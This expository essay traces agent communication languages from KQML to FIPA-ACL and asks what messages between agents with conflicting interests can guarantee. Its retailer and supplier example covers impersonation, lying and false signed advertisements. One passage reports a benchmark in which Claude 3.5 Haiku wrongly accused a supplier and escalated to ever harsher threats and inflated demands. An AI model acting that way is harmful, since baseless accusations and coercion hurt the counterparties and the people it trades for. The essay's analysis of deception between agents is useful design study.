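# Agent communication languages and interoperability protocols under conflicting interests

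## What a message between agents can and cannot guarantee

A software agent is a program that acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. It takes in information, chooses what to do within limits its owner has set, and often acts by sending messages to other programs. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "principal" in this sense, covering individuals, groups and other entities. Agents with different principals need a shared way to communicate, and engineers have built two kinds of standard for this. An agent communication language is a set of message types with defined meanings. An interoperability protocol specifies how agents find, call and answer each other or their tools. These standards range from KQML, a language of the early 1990s, to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A), which companies have been adopting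 since 2024.

Such standards specify how a message is formatted and sent, but not whether the receiver should rely on it. That question is pressing when the sender's principal would profit from the receiver's mistake.

Suppose a retailer uses a software agent to buy stock. On Monday the retailer's agent asks a supplier's agent for 50 boxes of goods by Friday. The supplier's agent replies that the warehouse holds 50 boxes and that it will deliver them by Friday at a stated price. The retailer's agent accepts and pays, but by Friday evening the goods have not arrived. Each transmission between the agents is a message, and the protocol is the set of rules both agents follow in exchanging messages, such as which fields an order must contain and which replies may follow it.

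### Informing, requesting, promising

The exchange contains a request, a piece of information and a promise. Philosophers call these speech acts because the speaker does something in saying something. Austin's *How To Do Things with Words* (1962) starts with obvious cases: naming a ship, making a bet, leaving a watch to one's brother in a will. A person who says "I bet you sixpence" in the right circumstances is making a bet, not describing one. Austin called such utterances performatives, and designers of agent languages later borrowed the word for the part of a message that marks what kind of act it is.

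The kind of speech act and its content can vary independently. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, a speaker can assert that a door is shut, ask whether it is shut or command that it be shut, while the content stays the same. Likewise, the buyer's agent requests "50 boxes by Friday" and the supplier's agent promises it.

Claims and promises also differ in purpose. Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he takes. If both lists say bacon but the man bought pork chops, the detective can correct his list by changing the word. The shopper's list was meant to guide what he bought, so editing it afterwards still leaves the household without bacon. A supplier's stock figure is like the detective's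 list, and correcting the figure fixes the error. A delivery promise is like the shopper's list, so changing "Friday" to "Monday" in the record doesn't make up for a missed delivery. A speaker can likewise take back a claim, whereas a promise lapses when the person who received it agrees to release the speaker.

Searle also ties each act to a state of mind, its sincerity condition. An assertion expresses a belief, a request expresses a desire, and a promise expresses an intention. Searle adds that speakers express the state even when they do not have it. An insincere promise can use exactly the same words as a sincere one, so the receiver may be unable to tell them apart. For software, it is also unclear what "belief" means. It could reasonably mean whatever the agent's stock records or working memory contain when it sends the message, but the buyer's agent normally cannot see either.

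Sincerity is one of several conditions. For a promise, the University of Edinburgh's *Language as action* lists two that concern the setting: the hearer wants the speaker to do the thing, and it is not already clear that the speaker would do it anyway. Austin's provisional list has six entries. There must be an accepted procedure with a conventional effect. The people and circumstances must be right for it. The participants must carry it out both correctly and completely. They must have any thoughts or intentions the procedure calls for, and they must act accordingly afterwards.

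Breaking one of the first four rules produces what Austin called a misfire, in which the act is not performed at all. If a ship's purser conducts a wedding that only the captain may conduct, nobody is married. Breaking one of the last two rules produces an abuse, in which the act is performed but is hollow. Someone who says "I promise" with no intention of following through has still promised. Austin insisted on this because if a promise were a report of an inward event, every cheat could use their lack of intention as an excuse. The retailer therefore still has a promise to hold the supplier to after an abuse, but may not have one after a misfire.

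### Five questions about one message

Austin's conditions, adapted to programs that send messages on behalf of absent owners, suggest five questions a receiver can ask about any message. Does the receiver understand it as the sender meant it? Did it come from the sender it names? Did the sender's principal authorise it? Is it true and sincere? What happens if the sender's side does not honour it? The answers are largely independent, which is easiest to see from cases where one guarantee fails and the other four hold.

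A message cannot guarantee that its receiver will understand it as the sender meant it. A supplier's agent may read "by Friday" as the day the goods must leave the warehouse, when the retailer meant the day they must arrive. The lorry then leaves on Friday afternoon and arrives on Monday, although nobody has lied or exceeded their powers. Agents can also misunderstand what kind of act a message performs. If the buyer's agent writes "Can you deliver 50 boxes by Friday?", the supplier's agent may take this as an enquiry, answer yes, and reserve nothing, while the buyer's agent records the yes as a promise. Austin noted that a promise normally requires someone to hear it and understand it as a promise, and that without this it is doubtful whether the promise was made at all. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds this hazard into a simulated year of online trading, in which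 a language-model agent runs shops and buys stock from suppliers. A classifier checks the agent's free-form messages, and if it detects an agreement to join a supplier's membership programme, the simulation charges the fee.

A sender may not be who it claims to be, even if it intends to keep its promise. Suppose the reply came from a reseller using the supplier's name. The reseller has 50 boxes, its owner has approved the sale, and it intends to deliver. On Friday the retailer's staff turn the reseller's lorry away because they accept goods only from companies they have vetted. An impostor who takes the money and disappears is a more familiar case, but it involves other failures besides the false identity.

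An agent's authority is separate from its identity. In this case the reply does come from the supplier's agent, and the goods exist, but the supplier has told its agent to take no order above 20 boxes without a manager's approval. The agent accepts an order for 50 anyway, and on Wednesday the manager declines it. The buyer could not have learned of the limit from proof that the message came from this agent. In Austin's parallel case, a passer-by smashes the bottle on a ship and announces a name for it. Everyone heard the words and knew who spoke them, but the ship still has no name because nobody had appointed the speaker to give it one. Whether the supplier is legally bound by the order is a separate question. Searle remarks that a person needs no office or institution to promise to come and see a friend. An agent trading for a company is never in that position, because its promise is meant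 to bind the company.

A message can be false even if the buyer's agent understands it perfectly, it comes from the right agent, and the supplier has authorised the sale. Suppose the supplier's agent reports 50 boxes when the warehouse holds 30. Even a sincere and competent effort to fulfil the order will fall short unless the supplier finds another 20 boxes by Friday.

The last question is whether the sender will keep its promise after sending the message. On Monday the supplier had the boxes and meant to ship them. On Thursday another customer offered more, and the supplier sold them to that customer instead. The agent's promise was sincere when made, so even a thorough check of Monday's message would have found no fault. The retailer needs some way to hold the supplier to its promise, such as a refund, a penalty, a deposit it can claim or a third party with power to decide, because otherwise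 the supplier loses nothing by selling the boxes elsewhere.

Protocols can help with these questions to different degrees. A required field for the arrival date removes the ambiguity about Friday. Signatures and registries can tie a message to a sender, and a signed record of what the principal has allowed can show the limit of 20 boxes. But no message format can guarantee that the boxes are in stock. A sender can sign a false message, although the signature makes it harder to deny having sent it.

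### Shared and opposed interests

The confusion over Friday left the retailer with no stock for the weekend and the supplier with an angry customer. Either would gladly have cleared it up on Monday if anyone had noticed. Hammond and colleagues call this miscoordination, which occurs when agents share a clear objective but cannot align their behaviour to achieve it. They use the term mainly for agents with identical preferences over outcomes, such as members of a team who win or lose together, but extend it to cases where the common interest dominates.

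In a driving demonstration, researchers trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. The trained pair failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, blocking the vehicle's path even though each was following a good rule, while untrained copies failed in only 2 of 40. The model is old and the test was small, but conventions that work well separately can also be incompatible when stronger models use them.

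When agents' interests agree, communication usually solves their coordination problems. One agent can announce what it will do and the others can plan around it, because the announcer has no reason to lie and the others have no reason to deviate. This reasoning fails under a conflict of interest, which here means a situation in which the sender gains if the receiver believes or does something that is worse for the receiver. (Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" differently, to mean any outcome among agents with mixed motives that could be improved for some without loss to the others.) For example, a supplier with 30 boxes may gain from saying it has 50 if the order would otherwise go to a rival and a late or partial delivery costs it little.

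The possibility of lying also hurts honest suppliers. Hammond and colleagues retell the economist George Akerlof's example of a used car whose condition is known to the seller but not the buyer. Sellers of good and bad cars alike will say their car is good, so the buyer, unable to tell them apart, may walk away from both. A supplier that really has 50 boxes faces this problem whenever its message is what economists call cheap talk, meaning that it is free to send, binds no one and cannot be checked. One solution is to pay for evidence, as car buyers do when they hire an inspector, but that expense is itself a cost of the conflict.

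Most trade involves both shared and opposed interests, often within one conversation. In one pairing from the simulation by Fan and colleagues, a supplier quotes 149.81 yuan for an item that the buyer can resell at 199.75. The lowest price the supplier would accept, which it keeps hidden, is 101.27. Any price between 101.27 and 199.75 leaves both better off than no deal, but within that range, every extra yuan for one is a yuan less for the other. So the buyer's agent has good reason to trust the supplier's agent about what "Friday" means and much less reason to trust it about its lowest price, even if both statements arrive in the same message.

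Hammond and colleagues think it reasonable to expect that miscoordination will tend to decrease as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. They don't expect the same improvement where agents' interests diverge, and warn that greater capability may make outcomes worse. For example, an agent that writes more clearly can also mislead other agents more effectively.

### Error and misstatement

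The false stock figure could have come about in at least two ways. Perhaps a clerk had sent out 20 boxes that morning but the database still showed 50, so the supplier's agent sincerely reported a wrong figure. Or the records showed 30 and the agent deliberately wrote 50 to win the order. An insincere statement can also turn out to be true. An agent whose records show 30 boxes may claim 50 when, unknown to it, another 20 have just come in. The buyer gets the goods and never learns that the agent was prepared to deceive it.

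Unlike Austin's speakers, an agent speaks for a principal, and either one can be the source of a false statement. If the supplier's managers enter a false figure in the database, the agent relays it accurately and the deceit is the principal's. A test of the agent's honesty would not detect this. A language model can also invent a figure that nobody at the supplier entered or wanted. The retailer receives the same sentence in both cases, but different people are responsible for it.

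### The empty loading bay

On Friday evening the retailer knows only that the boxes have not arrived. The cause could be the misread date, the rejected reseller, the order above the limit, the stale database, the lie, the better offer on Thursday or a broken-down lorry. The retailer cannot tell which from the missing boxes, because the causes differ in what happened earlier, mostly where it cannot see. The message log may reveal the ambiguity about Friday. Someone would have to check the supplier's instructions to its agent to discover the limit of 20 boxes, and the warehouse records as they stood on Monday to tell a stale figure from an invented one. Even those records would not expose a manager who had falsified them.

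A buyer that misjudges whether a shortfall came from deception or error is likely to choose a remedy that doesn't work. A more precise date field can help two honest agents that read "Friday" differently, but it won't stop a supplier from lying. Nor will a heavy penalty for lying prevent an honest misunderstanding. The buyer will drop good suppliers if it treats every shortfall as fraud, and will keep paying bad ones if it treats every shortfall as an error.

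An agent can also be mistaken about whether anything has gone wrong. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine and order stock by email. One of the weaker models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, checked its inventory once, before an order had arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken the money and sent nothing, although the supplier had shipped the goods. The model wrote increasingly severe threats every day, cut its deadlines from 30 days to one second, and at one point demanded $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50. Stronger models in the same study made a related mistake by assuming that goods had arrived by the morning of the expected date, when the delivery might come later that day. These models are long out of date, but the case shows that an agent can accuse another of bad faith merely because it checked its inventory too early.

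Evidence of real fraud may be just as thin. Of the 576 suppliers in the simulation by Fan and colleagues, 152 are fraudulent, and the simulation is designed so that no single observation identifies one. Some deliver only 60 to 70 per cent of what the buyer paid for, which on the retailer's order would mean 30 to 35 boxes. Others ship defective goods, but the simulation pools stock of the same product from all suppliers, so a high rate of customer returns does not show which supplier is responsible. Opening prices do not identify fraudulent suppliers either. These suppliers make concessions more slowly than even the toughest honest ones, but an agent has to haggle for several rounds to notice. In scoring the buyers, Fan and colleagues count the money lost to fraudulent suppliers without assessing intent, which they can do because they decided which suppliers were fraudulent. The retailer has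 no list of fraudulent suppliers and must decide by Monday whether to order from the same supplier again.

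## KQML and the sharing of knowledge between programs, 1990 to 1998

KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, came out of the Knowledge Sharing Effort, an American research programme whose main sponsor was the Defense Department's research agency (ARPA, also known as DARPA). The researchers wanted to assemble new systems from libraries of reusable parts instead of writing each one from scratch. *A semantics approach for KQML* (Labrou and Finin, 1994) gives the example of a company that wants software to schedule its meetings. Employees already keep calendars on their own computers, one database lists the staff, and another lists the conference rooms. A scheduling program could keep its own copy of this information or query the programs that already have it.

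*KQML as an agent communication language* (Finin, Labrou and Mayfield, 1995) describes how three working groups divided up the problem of sharing knowledge between programs. One designed a common notation for facts, called KIF. Another wrote shared vocabularies, or ontologies, so that a term such as "price" would have the same meaning in two programs. The third worked on how running programs should exchange questions and answers, and its main result was KQML. Experiments with KQML began in 1990.

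This work naturally assumed that programs would cooperate. All the programs in the scheduling example serve one company, which would gain nothing if its room database reported a free room as occupied. In one early application, researchers linked a planner, a scheduler, a knowledge base and a case-based reasoning tool to plan military transport. These programs were hard to link because they used different internal languages and their builders had not designed them to work together. However, Finin and colleagues expected KQML to be used between companies as well, and named electronic commerce as a possible use. Their reliability requirements cover authentication, privacy, malformed messages and fallible agents, but not agents that lie.

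### A message and its fields

Suppose the retailer's agent wants to know whether the supplier has 50 boxes in stock. In KQML it could send this message:

```
(ask-if
  :sender      retailer
  :receiver    supplier
  :reply-with  q1
  :language    Prolog
  :ontology    warehouse
  :content     "in_stock(boxes, 50)")
```

The first word, *ask-if*, is the performative, which the sender uses to ask whether the receiver considers the content true. The sender and receiver fields contain names, not network addresses. The reply repeats the label *q1* in its *in-reply-to* field, so the retailer's agent can match the answer to the question when it has several conversations open. The language field shows that the content is in Prolog, a logic programming language. The ontology field names the vocabulary that defines *in_stock*, including whether it counts boxes the supplier has already promised to someone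 else. If the supplier's agent finds the statement true, it replies with a *tell* message that has the same content.

Software that routes KQML messages can deliver them without understanding the content. This lets programs with very different internal languages use the same message format, but it also means the format cannot prevent nonsensical messages. Labrou and Finin remark that KQML cannot stop an agent from promising that the time is 12:30.

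### Finding someone to ask

The retailer's agent may not know which suppliers exist. KQML therefore provides for facilitators, agents that keep track of what other agents can do. The supplier's agent first sends the facilitator an *advertise* message containing the kind of KQML message it is willing to receive, here an *ask-if* about stock. The retailer's agent sends the facilitator a *recommend* message containing its question. The facilitator matches the two and replies with the supplier's name. The retailer's agent then sends the *ask-if* directly to the supplier's agent, which answers with a *tell*.

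The retailer's agent can instead ask the facilitator to act as a broker, putting the question to the supplier and forwarding the answer. In *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language*, Labrou and Finin specify that the forwarded answer leaves out the supplier's name, and that the retailer's agent should not conclude that the broker believes the answer. The retailer then has a claim about 50 boxes without knowing who made it. That matters little to colleagues pooling facts, but a buyer may want to know whom to hold responsible.

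### What "tell" and "advertise" mean

At first KQML's designers described the performatives only in ordinary English. Labrou and Finin then defined them by what the sender and receiver believe, know, want and intend, an approach known as mental-state semantics. Their definitions use four operators:

- Bel(A, P) means that P is true for agent A, or that A can prove it. For a Prolog program, this covers whatever the program can derive from its stored facts.
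- Know(A, S) means that A knows S, where S describes the state of an agent. The retailer's agent can Know that the supplier's agent believes there are 50 boxes, but the notation does not allow it to Know that there are 50 boxes.
- Want(A, S) means that A desires the state or action S to come about.
- Int(A, S) means that A intends S and has committed itself to a course of action towards it.

Proc(A, M) denotes the action of agent A processing message M. Each definition has preconditions, which should hold before the agents send and accept the message, and postconditions, which hold once they have done so. A completion condition describes the final state after the message has served its purpose. In the table, A is the sender and B is the receiver.

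| | tell(A, B, X) | advertise(A, B, M) |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | A states that it believes X | A states that it can and will process M if B sends it |
| Precondition for A | Bel(A, X), and A Knows that B Wants to know what A believes about X | Int(A, Proc(A, M)) |
| Precondition for B | B Intends to know what A believes about X | None |
| Postcondition for A | Know(A, Know(B, Bel(A, X))) | Know(A, Know(B, Int(A, Proc(A, M)))) |
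| Postcondition for B | Know(B, Bel(A, X)) | Know(B, Int(A, Proc(A, M))) |
| Completion | Know(B, Bel(A, X)) | Know(B, Int(A, Proc(A, M))) |

(In the definition of *tell*, the paper prints B's belief about X where the table has A's. This looks like a slip carried over from *ask-if*, in which B is the agent answering.)

The first precondition of *tell* is that the sender believes what it tells, and the receiver cannot check this. In their 1994 paper, Labrou and Finin summarize the precondition as "A does not lie". They set aside Searle's sincerity conditions because, they write, "we assume that all agents are sincere to the best of their ability".

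Even if that assumption fails, the receiver still Knows what the sender believes under the postcondition. Ordinarily, nobody can know something false, but here an agent can Know another agent's state simply because a message communicated it. If a supplier's agent has records showing 30 boxes but sends a *tell* for 50, the retailer's agent then Knows that the supplier's agent believes there are 50, although the supplier's agent has no such belief. The definitions make an exception only when the receiver answers *sorry* or *error*, the replies for messages it cannot handle.

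Whether a message is honest therefore depends on the code that produces it. The 1994 paper includes a short Prolog routine that answers *ask-if* by trying to prove the content, then sending *tell* if the proof succeeds and *deny* if it fails. An agent running this routine reports its records faithfully, even if they are out of date. A programmer could replace it with a routine that always sends *tell*, and the retailer's agent would receive the same message about 50 boxes.

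The commitment in *advertise* is weaker than it appears. Proc means only that the agent passes the message to whatever code it has for that performative. Labrou and Finin state that this does not guarantee that the code processes the message properly or conforms to their definitions. They still allow a receiver to infer from any *advertise* that the sender can process the message.

Labrou and Finin asked so little of the agents because they wanted programs of every kind, including databases and even thermostats, to be able to use KQML, and few of these contained anything like a model of belief. A programmer needed only a workable interpretation of Bel for their program. This made KQML easier to adopt, but left each programmer to decide what an agent's "belief" was.

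### Communication as teamwork

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque criticised KQML in a 1995 paper, *Communicative Actions for Artificial Agents*. *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language* (Smith and Cohen, 1996) summarises their argument that KQML's many performatives are essentially two kinds of act, requests and assertions, with varying contents. On this view, designers should define those two precisely and build the others from them. Smith and Cohen define a refusal, for example, as an assertion that the speaker will never commit to the requested action, and a counteroffer as a refusal followed by an assertion about what the speaker would agree to instead.

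They base these definitions on a theory of teams. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, had argued that people who act at the same time, even in a coordinated way, are not a team unless they also care about the state of the joint effort. In the version that Smith and Cohen use, two agents have a joint persistent goal, such as getting 50 boxes delivered by Friday, under three conditions. The first two are that they mutually believe the goal has not yet been achieved and that both want it achieved. The third is that each keeps pursuing the goal until they mutually believe that it has been achieved, is impossible or no longer serves its purpose. If one agent privately learns that any of these is true, it tries to make this known to the other.

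Smith and Cohen prove that a request followed by a confirmation creates such a goal. If the supplier's only lorry broke down on Wednesday, the supplier's agent would be committed to reporting the problem, so the retailer would not have to wait for a missed delivery to find out. Labrou and Finin's *tell* and *advertise* do not create that commitment.

The theory works less well for the supplier that sells the boxes to a higher bidder on Thursday. Smith and Cohen let an agent leave a team by announcing that it no longer has the goal. They concede in a footnote that one would like to call this a violation of the joint commitment, but that in their model they could so far conclude only that no joint commitment had existed. Austin had insisted that an insincere promise is still a promise, but in this model the supplier's change of mind removes the commitment that the retailer would accuse it of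 breaking.

Smith and Cohen's proofs also explicitly assume sincerity. If one agent wants another to believe something, it must also want the other to know it, and in this theory only truths can be known. Agents may be mistaken, but they never want others to hold false beliefs. A supplier that has 30 boxes and wants the buyer to believe it has 50 violates the assumption, so the proofs do not apply to it. Smith and Cohen acknowledge that one can model situations without the assumption, but they do not do so in the paper. Their theory improves on KQML where partners are willing but may fail, but it protects a buyer from a liar no better than KQML does.

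### How dialects arose

Smith and Cohen also complained that without a precise semantics, two designers could not be sure they understood a performative the same way. KQML's openness made such misunderstandings more likely. Finin and colleagues explain that an agent might handle only one or two performatives, and a community of agents could add new ones if its members agreed on their meaning. Anyone who implemented a performative from the official list had to follow the standard, but in 1995 the standard still consisted of descriptions in English.

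Different groups then implemented KQML in different ways. Researchers at Stanford built a version called ACL that required message content to be in KIF, while other KQML agents could use Prolog or the database language SQL. Lockheed had one KQML software package, and Loral and the University of Maryland Baltimore County had another. In both, application programmers had to write the code that gave each performative its effect. *A Proposal for a new KQML Specification* (Labrou and Finin, 1997) offered a revision in February 1997, when the original draft was almost four years old.

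Even Labrou and Finin's own definitions changed. In their 1994 version, an agent could open a conversation with *ask-if*, and the receiver had no preconditions to meet. In their later paper, an agent may send *ask-if* only if it knows that the receiver intends to process the question, normally because of an earlier *advertise*. An agent that followed the 1994 version could therefore open with an honest question and get an *error* from an agent that followed the later one. The later paper also rules out an unsolicited *tell*. Labrou and Finin suggested adding *proactive-tell* and *proactive-ask-if* to give agents more freedom, and left the choice of names to KQML's users.

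These failures are miscoordination, and a single specification that everyone followed would prevent them.

### Secret Agents and Secure KQML

In 1995 Finin and colleagues admitted that the KQML community had not yet dealt properly with security and authentication. *Secret Agents* (Thirunavukkarasu, Finin and Mayfield, 1995) proposed a remedy, which nobody had yet implemented. The sender computes a digest of its message, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. It encrypts the digest with its key and attaches the result in a new field. The receiver decrypts the attached digest and compares it with one computed from the message that arrived. If the two match, nobody has altered the message, and it came from someone who holds the key.

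The kind of key determines whether the sender can later deny having sent the message. If the supplier and retailer share one secret key, either could have produced the digest, so the supplier can accuse the retailer of forging it. With a key pair, the supplier signs with a private key that nobody else has, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. The supplier cannot plausibly deny sending the message. The retailer can still deny receiving it, because the scheme provides no proof of receipt.

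An impostor might also record a genuine message and resend it. To prevent this, each message carries a single-use identifier that the two agents agreed on in advance, and an encrypted identifier for the next message. Finin, Mayfield and Thirunavukkarasu note in *A Security Architecture for Agent Communication Language* that this protection is unavailable when a facilitator chooses the recipient, because the sender must know who the recipient will be.

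The first registration of a key is a further weakness. In an example from Thirunavukkarasu and colleagues, an agent called DarthVader could register as Yoda with the agent that stores everyone's keys if the real Yoda had not yet registered. An impostor could likewise register a supplier's name first, and its signatures would then pass every later check. Thirunavukkarasu and colleagues advise against using KQML for the first registration where this is a danger.

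The 1995 scheme also gave an agent no way to show that someone else had authorised it to act. Secure KQML, a later proposal with a partial prototype, added one. In *Secure Knowledge Query Manipulation Language*, Rabi, Finin and colleagues identify each agent by its public key and use signed certificates to link that key to a name, a group or a permission. An agent can delegate some of its powers to another, and a receiver can check the certificates against its own list of who may do what. Such a certificate could have stated the supplier's limit of 20 boxes. In the paper's example, a university's registration agent asks the accounts agent to check a student's certificate of eligibility. The accounts agent can refuse if the proof is insufficient, using a performative adapted from FIPA-ACL, a newer agent language.

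Secure KQML has three protocols for handling such requests, called Cooperative, SemiCooperative and MostCooperative. They differ in how much the receiver should do to identify or fetch missing certificates. A receiver can decline, but the protocols do not address whether the facts in a certificate are true.

### A false advertisement

Suppose the supplier advertises that it will process orders for 50 boxes by Friday. It uses *achieve*, the performative for asking an agent to make something true. The supplier doesn't have the boxes, and its agent has no code for handling orders. The supplier wants to be on the facilitator's list so that buyers will contact it before they contact its rivals.

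The facilitator receives a well-formed message with a performative it recognises. The conversation rules allow the message because an *advertise* may open a conversation and has no preconditions for the receiver. The sender's precondition is that the supplier's agent intends to process such orders. This is false, but the facilitator cannot inspect the agent's intentions. Under Labrou and Finin's definitions, the facilitator now Knows that the intention exists and may infer that the supplier's agent can process the orders. When the retailer's agent asks for a recommendation, the facilitator gives the supplier's name.

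The security checks do not stop the message either. The digest matches because nobody has altered the text, the signature is valid because the supplier sent it, and the identifier is fresh because the message is not a replay. Under Secure KQML, the certificates correctly show that the key belongs to the supplier and that the supplier has authorised its agent to advertise and take orders. These checks verify who made the claim about the stock and with what authority, but not whether the claim is true. The same limit applies to the signed Agent Cards that A2A agents can use today.

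If no boxes arrive, the retailer can use the signature to prove that the supplier sent the advertisement. But neither security proposal sets a penalty for a false signed claim, and the supplier can easily make its claim true by adding a routine that accepts each order and then discards it. Proc only requires an agent to pass a message to the code for handling it, so the advertisement is now true by Labrou and Finin's definition, and the signed record shows that the supplier did what it advertised.

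## FIPA-ACL and the rule that agents must be sincere, 1996 to 2002

The 1994 KQML paper states the assumption that agents are sincere. FIPA-ACL, the next major agent communication language, includes sincerity in the logic that defines each message. The language is named after the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body of companies and universities. Chiariglione (1997), in *A guided tour to FIPA*, dates the idea for FIPA to December 1995. Representatives of five companies signed the founding papers in Geneva in September 1996, and a month later FIPA chose four applications to guide its work, including an assistant that would plan and book travel.

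FIPA expected these agents to trade. In its first call for proposals, FIPA (1996) argued that travel services in an "open and free market economy" would need agents from different vendors to work together. It also said it would standardise only the external behaviour of systems, not their internal workings. Yet the language it adopted defines messages by what the sender believes and intends, which other companies cannot observe.

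### A language from telephone services

*Results of Torino meeting* (Chiariglione, 1997) reports that FIPA received 17 submissions for its January 1997 meeting in Turin. One of them, France Télécom's *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals* (Sadek, Bretier and Panaget), proposed ARCOL, the communication language of a dialogue system called ARTIMIS. People could talk to ARTIMIS by telephone, and it was demonstrated as a directory of France Télécom's voice-activated services. One component translated the caller's words into formal messages, another turned formal replies into words, and a reasoning unit between them decided what to do. Because the designers treated the caller as another agent, the reasoning unit could also exchange messages with other programs without the two language components.

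A telephone directory service has little to gain from misleading its callers, and ARCOL included rules for being helpful. The most basic rule required an agent that recognised another agent's intention to adopt that intention unless it had an objection. Sadek and colleagues explained that without a rule of this kind, an agent could understand a question perfectly and have no reason to answer it.

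They illustrated two optional rules with a hotel booking. A traveller's agent asks for a double room with a bath and satellite television for under 300 francs. The hotel has doubles at 350 and 450 francs, but none that meets the request. If its agent replies only that it has no such room, the traveller's agent may have to try up to nine combinations of bathroom and television. A more helpful reply is that no double costs under 300 francs and none has both a bath and satellite television. The traveller's agent can then infer that the hotel has more expensive doubles, and doubles with either a bath or satellite television. If the hotel's agent also suggests two rooms at 450 francs, one with a bath and one with satellite television, the traveller's agent can infer that no double under 450 francs has either feature.

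All of these inferences depend on the hotel's agent being honest and thorough. A hotel that had a double with a bath at 280 francs but wanted to sell the rooms at 450 could send the same reply. The traveller's agent would reach the same conclusions and stop looking for a cheaper room there.

Sadek and colleagues wrote that their system, ARTIMIS, was guaranteed to follow its theory, including keeping its commitments, because its inference engine executed the theory directly. A standard cannot guarantee this, since any company can write a program that sends the same messages without following the theory.

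FIPA adopted ARCOL's logic anyway. According to Sadek (2005), in *Artimis Rational Dialogue Agent Technology*, the formalism and semantics of FIPA-ACL come from ARCOL. The message format resembles KQML's. Labrou and Finin's *History, State of the Art and Challenges for Agent Communication Languages* describes the syntax as identical except for the names of some primitives. In a second call for proposals, FIPA (1997) planned a library of "cooperativity contracts", rules of helpful behaviour that developers would have to build into their agents. But the Communicative Act Library, which FIPA (2002) approved as a standard in December 2002, has no rule that an agent must adopt another's intentions. It does require agents to be sincere, in terms that FIPA (2000) had already used in a preliminary version.

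### "Inform", symbol by symbol

The library defines 22 types of message, which it calls communicative acts. They correspond to KQML's performatives. Each definition has feasibility preconditions (FP), which must hold for an agent to plan the act, and a rational effect (RE), which is the result an agent would choose the act to achieve. The definitions use a logic with these main operators:

- Bᵢ p means that agent i believes p. Beliefs can be false, but an agent's beliefs do not contradict each other.
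- Uᵢ p means that i is uncertain about p but thinks it more likely than not.
- Iᵢ p means that i intends to bring about p. The agent keeps this goal, and acts on it, until it believes that the goal has been achieved or cannot be.
- Done(a, p) means that action a has just taken place and that p was true just before it. Done(a) leaves out the condition.

Bifᵢ p is short for "i either believes p or believes its opposite", and Uifᵢ p is short for "i is uncertain about p but leans one way or the other".

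Let s be the supplier's agent, r the retailer's agent and φ the statement that the warehouse holds 50 boxes. The definition of *inform* then reads:

```
⟨s, inform(r, φ)⟩
   FP:  Bₛ φ  ∧  ¬Bₛ (Bifᵣ φ ∨ Uifᵣ φ)
   RE:  Bᵣ φ
```

The top line gives the act, in which s informs r that φ. The first precondition, Bₛ φ, is that the supplier's agent believes there are 50 boxes. The symbols ∧, ¬ and ∨ mean "and", "not" and "or". The rest of the line requires that the supplier's agent does not believe that the retailer's agent already has a view on φ. The supplier's agent need not find out whether the retailer's agent has one. If it believes that the retailer's agent leans towards φ, it should use *confirm* instead, and if it believes that the retailer's agent holds the opposite view, it should use *disconfirm* to deny that view. The rational effect, Bᵣ φ, is that the retailer's agent believes there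 are 50 boxes.

FIPA divides preconditions into those that make an act relevant and those that make an agent able to perform it. The requirement that the sender believe what it says is of the second kind, so an agent whose records show 30 boxes is, on this definition, unable to inform anyone that there are 50. Austin had classed insincerity as an abuse. FIPA treats it more like a misfire, as though the agent had not informed anyone, but the receiver still has a message marked *inform*.

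A further rule, Property 2, says that an agent that intends to perform an act must either believe the act is feasible or intend to reach a point where it believes so. An agent with no stock figure would therefore look one up before answering, and an agent that knew of only 30 boxes would need another 20 before it could inform the retailer that there were 50. This is a sensible way to program an agent that is meant to make true statements, but it leaves out the much easier option of sending the message without meeting the precondition.

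### What the receiver may conclude

FIPA's Annex A contains two rules about what an agent should conclude from an act it observes. In the annex, ⊨ marks a formula as valid, meaning it holds for all agents in all circumstances, and ⇒ means "if ... then".

```
Property 4:   ⊨ Bᵢ (Done(a) ∧ Agent(j, a) ⇒ Iⱼ RE(a))
Property 5:   ⊨ Bᵢ (Done(a) ⇒ FP(a))
```

Under Property 4, an observer i believes that whoever performed the act, j, intended its rational effect. Under Property 5, the observer believes that the act's preconditions held, as long as they are of a kind that persists afterwards. A belief about stock is of that kind. When the retailer's agent receives the message about 50 boxes, it can therefore reason as follows:

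```
1.  Bᵣ Done(⟨s, inform(r, φ)⟩)             r has received the message
2.  Bᵣ (Done(⟨s, inform(r, φ)⟩) ⇒ Bₛ φ)    Property 5
3.  Bᵣ Bₛ φ                                from 1 and 2
```

The retailer's agent concludes that the supplier's agent believes there are 50 boxes. If the supplier's agent is lying, this conclusion is false, and one could say that the retailer has simply been fooled. The false conclusion alone is not a contradiction, because the logic allows false beliefs.

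However, Property 5 holds for every agent, including the sender, so the supplier's agent must also believe that if it sent the *inform*, it believes φ. It knows it sent the message, so it believes that it believes φ. Agents in FIPA's logic are never wrong about their own states of mind, so the supplier's agent does believe there are 50 boxes. But by assumption it knows of only 30 and is lying about the rest. A deliberate lie is therefore a contradiction in this logic, and the same steps rule one out for any statement an agent knowingly makes.

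The standard's prose is more cautious than its formulas. Sadek and colleagues had written that an observer "has to come to believe" that the preconditions hold. FIPA changed this to "is entitled to believe", which suggests that a suspicious buyer may decline to believe it, but left the formula unchanged. FIPA also says that the receiver's belief in the content will depend on its trust in "the sincerity and reliability of the sender". The retailer can reasonably doubt the supplier's reliability, since the supplier's records may be out of date. But under Property 5, the retailer's agent already believes that the sender is sincere, so only reliability is left for it to judge.

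FIPA states that an act may fail to have its rational effect. In its example, Harry wants to hold a barbecue and asks Sally whether it is raining. He cannot assume that she will tell him, because she is independent and may be busy elsewhere. The example does not consider that Sally might want the barbecue to fail and falsely tell him the sky is clear.

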